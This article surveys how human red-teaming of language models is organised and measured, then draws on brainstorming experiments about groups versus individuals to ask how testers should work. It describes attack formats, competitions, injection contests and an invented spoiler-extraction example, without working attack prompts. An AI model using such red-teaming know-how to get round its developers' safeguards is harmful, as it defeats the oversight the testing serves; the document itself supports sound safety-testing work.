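# Group dynamics and idea diversity in human red-teaming of language models

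## How people red-team language models, alone and in groups

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful or unwanted behaviour so that its developers can fix the fault. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that read email or write code for a user. Developers train these models to refuse some requests and follow certain rules, but they can't foresee everything people will type, so testers look for cases where the training fails. Software can do some of this testing. People do the rest, and whoever organises them has to decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, and whether they should work alone or together. These decisions can affect how many different faults the testers find and how often several of them find the same one.

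The term "red team" comes from military exercises. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US armed forces were using it by the 1960s for teams that stood in for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins to a client's systems, and AI developers borrowed it from them. The term is still loosely defined. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) draws on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held for researchers, officials and companies. It reports general agreement that the practice had no settled best methods. It also points out that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, however many attacks fail.

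### From recruitment to report

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, follows. The company chooses testers based on what it wants to learn about a model. It then decides which version they will test, since testing a model without its safeguards reveals different things from testing the finished product. It gives the testers an interface, instructions and a format for writing up their results, and finally sorts the results.

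In autumn 2024, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) piloted a testing programme called ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. One of the three scenarios was a harmless one about an assistant for television viewers. MeriTalk reported that the assistant had to show expertise about a series and stay useful for ordinary questions without disclosing later episodes.

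Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, recruited testers for the exercise. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enter and that 457 people enrolled. The instructions in NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* suggested asking for plot points and season endings, using indirect methods, and trying to confuse the spoiler protections. For example, a tester might ask whether a character is worth getting attached to, and the attack would succeed if the assistant answered that she dies in the third season.

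Someone still has to make that judgement, and it is not always so easy. An assistant that replies "perhaps not too attached" has arguably also revealed the ending. NIST planned for professional assessors to annotate the output, and NIST (2025) combined their judgements with the testers' own perceptions. Other organisers leave the decision to the testers, a panel or a program.

In the last step, testers report what they found. OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt, the model's answer, the kind of harm, a level of risk and any notes on how they arrived at it. Staff then decide whether the output breaks an existing policy or the policy itself needs to change. They can also turn the prompts into an automatic test for later models. Outsiders often see little of this. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises and found that the organisers had published specific examples of harmful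 output in only three. Two years later, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster by Ji and Shea-Blymyer for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, still described reporting as inconsistent.

### The main formats

The cheapest way to gather many testers is a crowd task, a paid job posted online. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a well-known one in 2022. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints its instructions, which told workers that "your goal in this task is to make the AI behave badly". The instructions gave four example topics and encouraged workers to make up their own. Sessions lasted about half an hour. A similar task at Meta had tighter rules, under which workers had to get a chatbot to use offensive language by sending messages of no more than 30 words that contained no clearly offensive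 words.

Public competitions pay prizes instead of wages. The security company Gray Swan hosts several on its website, the Arena. One ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. Entrants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which, and received new target behaviours each week, according to Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The site responded in real time, so entrants could adjust an attack and try again at once. A 2025 OpenAI competition attracted over 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The format is still spreading, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for the Arena's latest version.

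Live events bring testers together for a few hours or days, often at a conference. At DEF CON in 2023, visitors looked for one-off prompts that would produce unwanted output. The organisers made the 2024 event more like a realistic evaluation (CSET, *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, 2024). Competitors wrote up flaws in a model from the Allen Institute for AI and a panel of judges assessed them, according to one winner's account (CSET, *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*). In October 2024, Humane Intelligence brought red-teamers from among the 30 top scorers in the ARIA exercise to CAMLIS, a security conference, and split them into two teams to attack office software from four companies.

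Workshops with specialists are usually smaller. Organisers choose participants for what they know and often seat people from different professions together. Feffer, Qian and colleagues mention a health-care exercise with 12 groups of three to five people. Specialists can also test models without meeting. OpenAI has sought out scientists, lawyers and people who know regional politics to test its models individually or through outside organisations.

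Finally, some companies employ their own testers. Microsoft's in-house team had tested more than 100 products by January 2025 (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Internal teams can test a model before it is ready to show outsiders, or when trade secrets or legal concerns prevent outside testing. But their members share an employer and may well share its blind spots. Microsoft has since added an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, which Siva Kumar presents as a way to identify emerging risks (2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*).

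Across these formats, red teams differ in who the testers are. A crowd red team is many people recruited without regard to special knowledge, while an expert red team is a smaller group chosen for knowledge of a subject or skill at attacking systems. The two often work under different conditions too. In the exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed, crowds had strict time limits and experts had few, so any difference in what they found could come from the time limits as much as from expertise.

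### Attacks, findings and how to count them

An attack is one attempt by a tester, whether a single prompt or a whole conversation, to make the model misbehave. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ all attacks

Organisers and researchers routinely use this figure to compare models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons are unsound. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model, and a more lenient judge raises the rate even though the model has not changed. Counting the best of several tries per prompt also raises it.

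Success rates also depend on what "all attacks" includes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 entrants could try an attack and read the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. Of the submissions, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

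The rate does not measure how varied the attacks were, whichever denominator is used. Measuring variety requires counting findings. A finding is a distinct fault of the model, shown by one or more successful attacks. Coverage is the share of the model's faults, or of a list of fault types, that an exercise has found. Redundancy is how much testers repeat one another's attacks or findings.

An invented example shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose that 50 testers send 5,000 attacks to a television assistant and that 1,000 of them produce a spoiler, for a success rate of 20%. An analyst reads the 1,000 transcripts and sorts them by what went wrong:

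| Fault | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Drops the rule for anyone who claims to have seen the whole series | 612 |
| Reveals a character's fate when discussing the actor's career | 274 |
| Gives away events when listing the titles of later episodes | 83 |
| Applies the rule in English but not in Spanish | 29 |
| Loses track, in a long conversation, of how far the viewer has got | 2 |

The 1,000 successful attacks expose only five different faults, so 995 of them repeat an earlier finding. Suppose the developers had planted 20 faults in the assistant, so that the total is known. The first group's coverage is then 5 out of 20, or 25%. A second group might succeed with only 100 of 5,000 attacks, a rate of 2%, yet find 12 of the 20 faults. Its success rate would be a tenth of the first group's, but its coverage would be 60%, more than twice as high.

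Repetition has some value, because the 612 attacks in the first row suggest that ordinary users will run into that fault too, and their different wordings would help to check a repair. The count of five also depends on the analyst, who could have split the first row by the kind of claim the testers made. With a real model, nobody knows how many faults there are, so organisers have to estimate coverage or measure it against a list.

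Real competitions show a similar gap between successes and possible findings. In the Arena contest of spring 2025, entrants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). They targeted 44 behaviours in 22 models, which makes at most 968 combinations of behaviour and model, or an average of 64 successes for each. Counting underlying weaknesses instead could give more than 968 findings, if several weaknesses lead to the same behaviour, or far fewer, if one weakness accounts for many combinations. In their own competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked on 21 of 41 behaviours and across several families of models.

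Organisers seldom remove this kind of repetition from their counts. Dziemian and colleagues discarded an attack only if it was identical to another on the same model and behaviour, so a copy with one word changed would count as new. OpenAI's 2025 challenge came closer to counting distinct findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it invited participants to submit up to five distinct issues, each with a report that others could reproduce.

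### Nominal and interacting groups

Testers who talk to each other might duplicate less work, because they know what their colleagues have already found. Psychologists have studied a version of this idea in research on brainstorming, which distinguishes interacting groups from nominal groups. In an interacting group, people hear or see one another's ideas as they work. In a nominal group, members work alone, and someone later pools their results and removes the duplicates.

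Suppose four testers work together at one screen for an hour and find nine faults, while four others each work alone for an hour and find six, five, five and four. The group found nearly twice as many faults as the average lone tester, but it also used four times as much labour. The lone testers' lists add up to 20 faults, which makes the group look poor, but that total counts some faults two or three times, whereas the group wrote each fault down once. If removing duplicates leaves 11 faults, the fair comparison is nine against 11, because both sides used four hours of labour and each fault is counted once.

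On this measure, the group in the example did worse by working together. Its members may have spent time waiting for their turn to speak, which psychologists call production blocking, or they may have stayed too close to the first idea mentioned. With other numbers, working together could have helped. The comparison is fair only if the same judge assesses both sides, using the same rule for what counts as a duplicate.

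Most human red teams seem to be closer to nominal groups, whose members work separately. The evidence comes from Feffer, Qian and colleagues, who gathered 228 accounts of red-teaming, 190 about automated methods and 38 about exercises with people. They mainly studied the wording of instructions, but they also coded how people worked. They list 14 of the 38 exercises as individual and five as team-based. They also list 11 as asynchronous (people took part at different times) and eight as synchronous.

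Both pairs of numbers add up to 19, so half of the exercises are not coded for collaboration and half are not coded for timing. Only 11 are coded for both. All four team-based exercises among those 11 were synchronous, and five of the seven individual ones were asynchronous. Teamwork and synchronous sessions therefore tend to occur together, which would make it hard to separate their effects by comparing published exercises.

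The coding is also rough. Feffer, Qian and colleagues describe a Korean study of regional stereotypes as asynchronous in one place but leave it out of the 11, and in one of the 14 individual exercises, security professionals attacked computer systems rather than a language model. The 38 exercises also include only those that someone chose to make public. The tally is good enough to suggest that working alone is more common, but not to estimate how much more common.

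The labels also don't match the psychologists' terms exactly. Members of a "team" may divide up a list of harms and barely speak until the end. People who work alone may still influence one another, for example by swapping tips in a chat channel during a competition. They may also be influenced by the same things. Participants in the Korean study received cards with strategy hints, and everyone in Anthropic's crowd task read the same four example topics before typing a first message.

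## Experiments comparing groups with people working alone

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, did much to popularise the idea that people think of more when they work together. He introduced brainstorming in 1939, according to *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming* (Blomstrom, 2000), and set out its rules in a 1953 book. Under these rules, participants should produce as many ideas as they can, welcome wild ones, build on others' suggestions and criticise nothing. Osborn claimed that the average person following them could think up "twice as many ideas when working with a group" as alone.

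Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of that claim in 1958. They gave the same three problems to 12 groups of four men and to 48 individuals, all of whom followed Osborn's rules and worked for 12 minutes. Afterwards they randomly sorted the 48 individuals into 12 nominal groups of four. Diehl and Stroebe (1987) recount in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the interacting ones.

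The interacting groups also had fewer rare ideas, meaning ones that hardly anyone else suggested. According to *Fluency Flexibility and Originality as a Function of Group Size*, Taylor and colleagues concluded that working in a group may channel people's thinking in similar directions. For a red team, that would be a separate problem from producing fewer ideas, because testers who think alike will miss the same faults. But this was an interpretation, and the groups could have had fewer rare ideas simply because they produced fewer ideas of every kind.

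In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this type. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. Most participants in this research have been students, but *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) studied 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M, and nominal groups did better there too.

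Later studies have repeated the result. Miller (2009) ran the comparison as a classroom exercise and found a sizeable advantage for nominal groups in data from 105 student groups. Blomstrom also found an advantage for nominal groups, among 68 groups, and found that brief training helped. Interacting groups benefited more from a session of about 15 minutes than from one of about seven. Neither training nor working apart changed the quality of the ideas.

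### Free riding and fear of judgement

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups do worse than people working alone. They began with free riding, or leaving the work to others. People are tempted to do this when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when one more contribution seems unlikely to matter.

Harkins and Petty showed in 1982 that free riding affects idea generation. Their participants wrote uses for an object on cards and dropped the cards into a common box, so nobody could trace an idea to its author. People who believed that everyone had a different object produced more ideas than people who believed that everyone had the same one. The study did not compare interacting groups with the pooled ideas of people working alone, so it could not show how much of the usual gap between the two free riding explains. Its result might still be a reason for organisers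 to give testers separate targets.

For their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe recruited 48 boys aged 15 to 17 and asked them how to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers. The boys worked for 15 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Half expected the experimenters to assess each person's performance separately, and half expected them to assess the combined output of four people. If free riding caused the loss, the promise of individual assessment should have eliminated it.

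Individual assessment raised output in both interacting groups and nominal groups, whose members worked alone, but the gap between them remained large. Under individual assessment, interacting groups averaged 32 different ideas and nominal groups 84. Under collective assessment, the averages were 24 and 65. Whether people worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in output, and the assessment instructions accounted for 8%. These percentages are rough because each of the four conditions had only three groups, but the averages are far apart.

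On average, the boys' ideas were no more original or feasible in nominal groups than in interacting groups, or the reverse. Nominal groups had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall. Under individual assessment, they averaged 13 good ideas, compared with three for the interacting groups.

An earlier experiment by Collaros and Anderson suggested that evaluation apprehension, the fear of how other people will judge an idea, could matter in groups of mixed experience. Groups produced the least when every member believed that all the others had worked in such groups before, and the most when members were told nothing about experts. This could discourage an organiser from mixing novices with veterans, although Diehl and Stroebe pointed out that the participants may have thought their own efforts unnecessary.

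In the second Tübingen experiment, 36 male psychology students worked alone on two topics each. Some believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and others believed that a video of their session would be used to teach psychology classes. The rest had no audience. Averaged over the topics, students without an audience produced about 47 ideas, compared with about 26 for students with either kind of audience. Diehl and Stroebe had expected a larger drop on politically sensitive topics but did not find one.

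So an audience can sharply reduce output, even for someone working alone. To test whether this effect explains why interacting groups produce fewer ideas, the third experiment also added the mirror and camera to group sessions. If group members already hold back because they fear one another's judgement, observers should have little further effect on them and a larger effect on lone workers. With observers, the average fell from 92 ideas to 72 in nominal groups and from 44 to 38 in interacting groups.

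That is the predicted direction, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, and with 64 students spread over eight conditions, there were only two groups in each. The experiment therefore can't rule out that fear of judgement contributes. But fear of judgement seems unlikely to be the main cause, because nominal groups averaged at least 66 ideas in every condition, while interacting groups never averaged more than 52.5.

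### Production blocking

The remaining explanation was production blocking, the loss of ideas caused by waiting for a turn to speak. Diehl and Stroebe could not remove turn-taking from group conversation, so their fourth experiment imposed it on people working separately. Sixty psychology students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some worked in ordinary groups of four and some alone. The others sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a display of four lights, one per participant. A sensor switched on a person's light when they spoke and switched it off after 1.5 seconds of silence.

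Some of the people with lights could speak only when nobody else's light was on. Half of them heard the others through earphones, and the other half heard nothing. Other participants had the same lights but were allowed to ignore them.

| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Heard others' ideas | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face group | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
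| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 102.67 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106.00 |

People who had to obey the lights without earphones and people who could ignore the lights all sat alone, heard nobody and had no colleague listening. Only the first set had to wait, and the average was 46 ideas with that rule and 103 without it. Among those who had to wait, hearing the others made no significant difference. Waiting was thus enough to produce as large a loss as in a real group, without any group discussion.

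This is the strongest evidence in the series because it reproduces the loss rather than just failing to remove it. It also used only three groups per condition. All participants expected to be assessed individually, so the experiment does not rule out that free riding adds to the loss in ordinary groups. No condition let people hear one another without having to wait, so the experiment could not show whether other people's ideas would help without the waiting.

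A 1992 thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, varied both outside evaluation and production blocking among 171 students in groups of three. Groups with little blocking generated significantly more ideas, and outside evaluation had no significant adverse effect.

A shortage of speaking time does not explain blocking well, even though four people had to share 15 minutes. In the Tübingen recordings, talk filled only 73% of the time in the face-to-face groups of the fourth experiment, and groups in the first experiment had voiced more than 90% of their ideas after 10 to 12 minutes. Diehl and Stroebe suggested instead that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which prevents them from developing new ones. They also thought that group members may relax and let others talk, while a person alone feels obliged to fill the silence.

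In a 1991 paper subtitled *Tracking Down the Blocking Effect*, they again identified blocking as the main cause. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx then simulated the waiting for individuals at computer terminals in three experiments, reported in *Production blocking and idea generation*. They hypothesized that a delay between having an idea and voicing it interferes with the search for the next one. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) reviewed three decades of this research in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and concluded that blocking does interfere with thinking in this way.

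Unpredictable waiting also matters in the theory. In 1972, Bouchard found that groups did better when members spoke in a fixed order and said "pass" if they had nothing to add. Diehl and Stroebe attributed the improvement to less free riding, because silence is noticeable when each person has a turn. Knowing when their turn would come may also have helped members.

In a 1999 study, Nijstad and colleagues found that groups working without time pressure made up for their productivity loss by persisting longer. An organiser who pays testers by the hour would still pay more for the same number of ideas.

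### Pooling the results

*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) is a meta-analysis of the earlier experiments. Interacting groups did significantly worse than nominal groups in both the quantity and quality of their ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when participants spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

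The loss was also greater when the members of the nominal group had been truly alone than when they had worked separately in one another's presence. At live red-teaming events, people often test separately in a crowded room. They don't have to wait for anyone, but the meta-analysis gives some reason to expect less from them than from people testing at home.

Mullen and colleagues argued that these patterns fitted social explanations, such as discomfort at being observed, much better than procedural ones such as blocking. Stroebe and Diehl rejected this, arguing that interacting groups always have to take turns and nominal groups never do, so comparing larger and smaller losses shows only what strengthens or weakens the effect of turn-taking. Their reply is persuasive on this point. Comparing interacting groups with one another cannot reveal the effect of a cause present in all of them, whereas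 the experiment with the lights varied turn-taking directly. Two of the patterns would also follow from blocking, since larger groups wait longer and people who write need not wait.

Nobody in the dispute doubted that the loss exists. Mullen and colleagues called the long popularity of brainstorming "unequivocally and substantively misguided". Byron quotes this passage when asking why the method is still so widespread.

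### Why groups believe they do better

Organisations keep using group brainstorming partly because it feels productive. A psychology textbook from BCcampus, a Canadian publisher of open teaching material, reports that members of brainstorming groups rate themselves as more productive than people who work alone, even when the group has done poorly. Pinsonneault and colleagues (1999), in *Electronic Brainstorming*, call this the illusion of productivity and suggest that it explains the method's continued use.

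The counts from the experiment with the lights show how the illusion could arise. Face-to-face groups produced 56 ideas per session on average, while four people working alone produced 106 between them, which is about 27 each, or slightly more before removing duplicates. Group members therefore saw their group produce about twice as many ideas as one person would alone, as Osborn had promised. They could not see the longer list that the same four people would probably have made separately.

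Working alone can also seem less productive than it is. In the third Tübingen experiment, lone participants felt somewhat less at ease than group members, and a sizeable minority said they had too much time, while some group members said they had too little. A tester who spends the last ten minutes of a session idle may well conclude that the session failed, and one who could not get a turn to speak may conclude that the group had plenty of ideas. Feedback forms would then favour groups, even though they are less productive.

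### Writing and typing instead of speaking

If groups produce fewer ideas mainly because members have to wait their turn, people should do better when they can record ideas as they occur. Street found in 1974 that groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a recorder. In electronic brainstorming, participants sit at linked computers, type whenever they like and read one another's contributions on the screen. In principle, this lets them exchange ideas without waiting.

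Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992), in *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, compared typing ideas with speaking them in two laboratories. At Queen's University in Canada, 120 undergraduates worked in groups of two, four and six. At the University of Arizona, 144 worked in groups of six and 12. In both places, the larger groups generated more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas when they typed than when they spoke.

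Outperforming a spoken discussion is an easy test, though, because spoken discussions do so badly. Pinsonneault and colleagues used a harder one, comparing nominal groups, whose members worked alone, with groups that spoke, typed anonymously or typed under their own names. They included newly formed and established groups, and topics that were more and less socially sensitive. Overall, the nominal groups significantly outperformed all the others. They did at least as well as the electronic groups even under conditions that should have favoured the electronic groups.

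In *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and Valacich (1999) agreed that small groups would do no worse, and possibly better, as nominal groups, whose members work alone. For large groups, they argued that brainstorming by computer had clear benefits over both brainstorming aloud and working alone. Pinsonneault and colleagues replied in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that neither theory nor experiments had yet established these benefits for groups of nine or more. Both sides agreed that linking four or five people by computer would not make them more productive than working alone, but they disagreed about larger groups, which is the relevant case for competitions where many entrants share a chat channel.

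The length of a session may matter as much as the size of the group. *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* describes an experiment in which nominal groups produced more ideas than electronic groups in the first period and fewer in the last. People may have plenty of their own ideas at first and find other people's suggestions useful once those run out. If so, short experiments would favor nominal groups, and testers in a red-teaming exercise that lasts for days might benefit from seeing one another's work after a while.

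### Working alone before meeting

Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested a similar arrangement with 44 product-design students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students, all trained in generating ideas, invented products for a sports shop and for student rooms. In the team condition, four students worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid condition, each student worked alone for ten minutes, then joined three others for 20 minutes to share ideas and add new ones. Every student did both, which reduced the influence of differences in talent.

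Hybrid groups averaged 28.5 ideas, about 2.4 times the teams' average of 11.8, for the same hours of work. The paper also measured quality more carefully than most earlier studies. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the ideas from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings for each idea, and 88 students rated how likely they would be to buy the products. The average hybrid idea scored 4.79 for commercial value and the average team idea 4.52. The gap was wider for each group's best five ideas, which scored 6.03 for hybrid groups and 5.18 for teams. A longer list gives more chances of an outstanding idea, so a small advantage in average quality can become a larger one among the best ideas.

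No group spent the whole 30 minutes apart, so the experiment shows that starting with ten minutes alone was better than working as a team throughout, but it doesn't show whether the following 20 minutes together added anything. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* reported the opposite result from an earlier version of the research, in which traditional teams produced the better top ideas. The finding about the number of ideas agrees with decades of other experiments and is much more reliable than the finding about the best ideas.

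Girotra and colleagues also examined Osborn's advice to build on other people's suggestions. Three coders classified each product idea on three dimensions, such as the type of product and its main benefit, and counted how many dimensions matched those of the previous idea. The average was 2.41 in teams and 2.20 in hybrid groups. Ideas that resembled the previous one were no better than others and, in one analysis, were worse.

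The score measures resemblance, so it cannot distinguish a group deliberately improving an idea from one stuck on a theme. Either way, resemblance is relevant to red-teaming, because a team whose attacks each stay close to the last one may understand a single fault very well while leaving most of the model unexplored. A simple count of different ideas would not reveal this redundancy. The application to red-teaming is speculative, since it rests on a small difference in product ideas.

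### Choosing among the ideas

A longer list of ideas is more useful if people can pick out the good ones. In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) had nominal and interacting groups generate and select ideas, half of them in two stages and half doing both at once. Nominal groups generated more ideas, and their ideas were more original but less feasible. However, the ideas they selected were no better than those selected by interacting groups, and overall, selection was not significantly better than chance.

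Girotra and colleagues found a similar weakness. They compared each group's ranking of its own ideas with the panels' ratings, and the correlation was always below 0.2, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. Hybrid groups ranked their ideas somewhat better than teams did, but the students' private rankings, made before the groups met, predicted the panels' ratings better than either. On commercial value, the five ideas that hybrid groups selected averaged 4.63, while all their ideas averaged 4.79, so choosing at random might have worked as well.

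Red-teamers can often try an attack instead of debating its merits, so poor judgement harms them less as long as attempts take little effort. It could still hurt when a team has time for only one elaborate attack, or must decide which of many successful attacks to report. Stroebe and colleagues add that people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. If testers share that preference, they will spend their time on familiar attacks that seem likely to work, and a team that meets to agree on a plan could discard the unusual ideas its members had while working alone.

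### From suggestions to attacks

How well these results apply to red-teaming depends first on whether testers have to wait for one another. Four specialists sharing one screen do, perhaps more than a brainstorming group does, because they sit through the model's replies as well as their colleagues' remarks. Testers with their own laptops don't have to wait, even if they work in the same room. Many team exercises probably fall in between, with members typing separately and talking now and then, so the large losses in the Tübingen experiments are a poor guide to what those teams would lose.

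The tasks were also unusually easy to start. Anyone can suggest a way to reduce unemployment, whereas testing a medical chatbot may require a doctor who recognises a dangerous answer and a tester who knows how to provoke one. Neither could do the whole job alone, so pooling lists they made separately would not replace working together. Girotra and colleagues mention a conjecture by Kavadias and Sommer that groups may have done poorly in experiments because the problems were simple. They also cite Sutton and Hargadon, who argued from observations at the design company IDEO that the laboratory differs from the settings where firms use brainstorming.

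Most sessions in these experiments lasted between 12 and 30 minutes, and most participants were students with no stake in the outcome. Anthropic's crowd workers, with their half-hour tasks, were in a fairly similar situation. But the Arena's entrants had a month and were competing for prize money, so they had time to exhaust their first ideas and a reason to keep their good ideas to themselves.

The largest difference from red teaming is that brainstormers don't find out whether their ideas work. The experiments counted suggestions whether or not they would have worked. A red team's attacks succeed or fail, so a group with half as many ideas as people working alone could find as many faults if discussion doubled its success rate. The quality ratings are the closest substitute for a success rate, and they give little reason to expect such an improvement. When Diehl and Stroebe reviewed the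 earlier studies, they found no consistent pattern in average quality or in the number of good ideas.

Still, a judge's rating after the session differs from an immediate reply that a group can discuss and use. In *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004) studied groups whose ideas had to fit evidence. This is closer to red-teaming, where every reply from the model gives the group new evidence.

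## How other people's ideas narrow or widen a search

Testers who type separately don't have to wait for one another, but someone still has to decide whether to show them one another's attacks. Seeing a colleague's attack may prompt a tester to try something they would never have tried otherwise, or it may lead the whole team to keep trying variations on one trick. Psychologists have found both effects in experiments, and a theory of how people search their memories helps explain when each is likely.

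### Anchoring and fixation

In psychology, anchoring usually means the pull of a first number on a later estimate, which is narrower than what people sometimes mean when they say a group has "anchored" on its first idea. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes adjustment from an anchor as a shortcut that people usually take in numerical predictions. It often works, but it leads to predictable errors.

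Anchoring has a large effect on people's estimates. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, estimates made after high and low anchors differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a person who saw a high anchor will give a higher estimate than a person who saw a low one about 72% of the time. But the results varied widely between studies. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports weaker or no effects for random numbers, for people with relevant knowledge and for people with an incentive to be accurate. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found stronger effects when the anchor was extreme or when people had other things to keep in mind.

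In red-teaming, anchoring is mainly a problem when people rate how serious a fault is. Suppose a tester rates a leaked ending four out of five for severity, and a second assessor sees that figure before rating it. The second rating will probably be closer to four than it would have been otherwise. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a colleague's rating, unlike a random number, contains information. But the two ratings are no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the fault is serious. The assessors can avoid this problem by writing down their ratings before comparing them.

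Writing attacks differs from rating faults because there is no correct number to estimate. The danger is fixation, which means staying close to examples already seen and leaving other kinds of idea unexplored. A tester might rate faults accurately and still write 20 versions of the same attack, and hiding other people's severity ratings would not prevent that.

### Searching memory for ideas

*How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) presents a theory called "search for ideas in associative memory", or SIAM. The theory treats coming up with ideas as a two-stage search that people repeat many times.

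The search begins with a cue, whatever the person has in mind, such as a word in the instructions or the last idea. The cue activates a cluster of related knowledge in long-term memory. The person then turns this knowledge into ideas by combining parts of it or applying it to the problem. One idea often leads to another from the same cluster, so ideas tend to come in runs. Eventually the cluster yields nothing new, and the person needs a different cue to activate a different cluster. People stop after enough failed searches.

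A tester trying to get spoilers out of a television assistant might start with the word "actor". The word brings to mind contracts, interviews and award ceremonies, and each suggests a question that could lead the assistant to reveal who leaves the series. After four or five questions, the tester runs out of ideas. Then she notices that the assistant's menu offers Spanish, which prompts a new series of questions.

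The task can also supply cues. *Theoretical exploration of task features that facilitate student sensemaking in physics* (2023) uses SIAM to argue that physics problems with a real-world context are more likely to prompt varied trains of thought. This is a conjecture about students, but by the same reasoning, a tester asked to play a viewer halfway through the third season would have more to start from than one told only to find spoilers.

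Which cluster comes to mind depends on how strongly it is linked to the cue. An earlier theory of memory by Raaijmakers and Shiffrin, on which SIAM draws, expresses this as a simple ratio:

chance of activating a cluster = strength of its link to the cue ÷ total strength of all clusters' links to the cue

An example with invented numbers shows why another person's idea can either help or hinder a search. Suppose the cue "spoilers" is linked to three clusters in a tester's memory, with a strength of 6 for pretending to have seen the series, 3 for actors' careers and 1 for foreign languages. The chances of starting with each are then 60%, 30% and 10%. If a colleague mentions an attack in Spanish, and this raises the strength of the languages cluster from 1 to 6, the total becomes 15 and the chance of starting with languages rises from 10% to 40%.

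If the colleague instead mentions pretending to have seen the series, and this doubles the strength of that cluster to 12, the tester's chance of exploring it rises from 60% to 75%, and the chance of exploring languages falls to about 6%. The Spanish attack drew attention to a cluster the tester would probably have missed, but here the same process makes the tester's most obvious idea even harder to leave. If everyone on a team hears about the series attack, they are all more likely to start in the same place.

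### Why waiting interrupts a train of thought

SIAM also explains why production blocking does more harm than the lost speaking time alone would. People who are holding an unspoken idea in mind have less room for the cue and the knowledge it activated. If the wait is long, that knowledge fades, and they have to search for it again instead of moving on to the next idea in the run. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) notes that they may also forget the idea they were holding.

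Nijstad and colleagues used computer terminals to simulate waiting for a turn, and found that delays caused two problems. Relatively long delays disrupted the organisation of people's ideas, as would be expected if waiting cuts short runs of related ideas. Unpredictable delays made people less flexible, probably because they had to stay ready for a turn that could come at any moment and so couldn't start searching for a new kind of idea.

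These delays came between having an idea and expressing it. A tester waiting for a chatbot's reply has already sent the attack and has less to remember, so the findings don't show that slow replies do the same harm. The findings apply better to a team that shares one screen.

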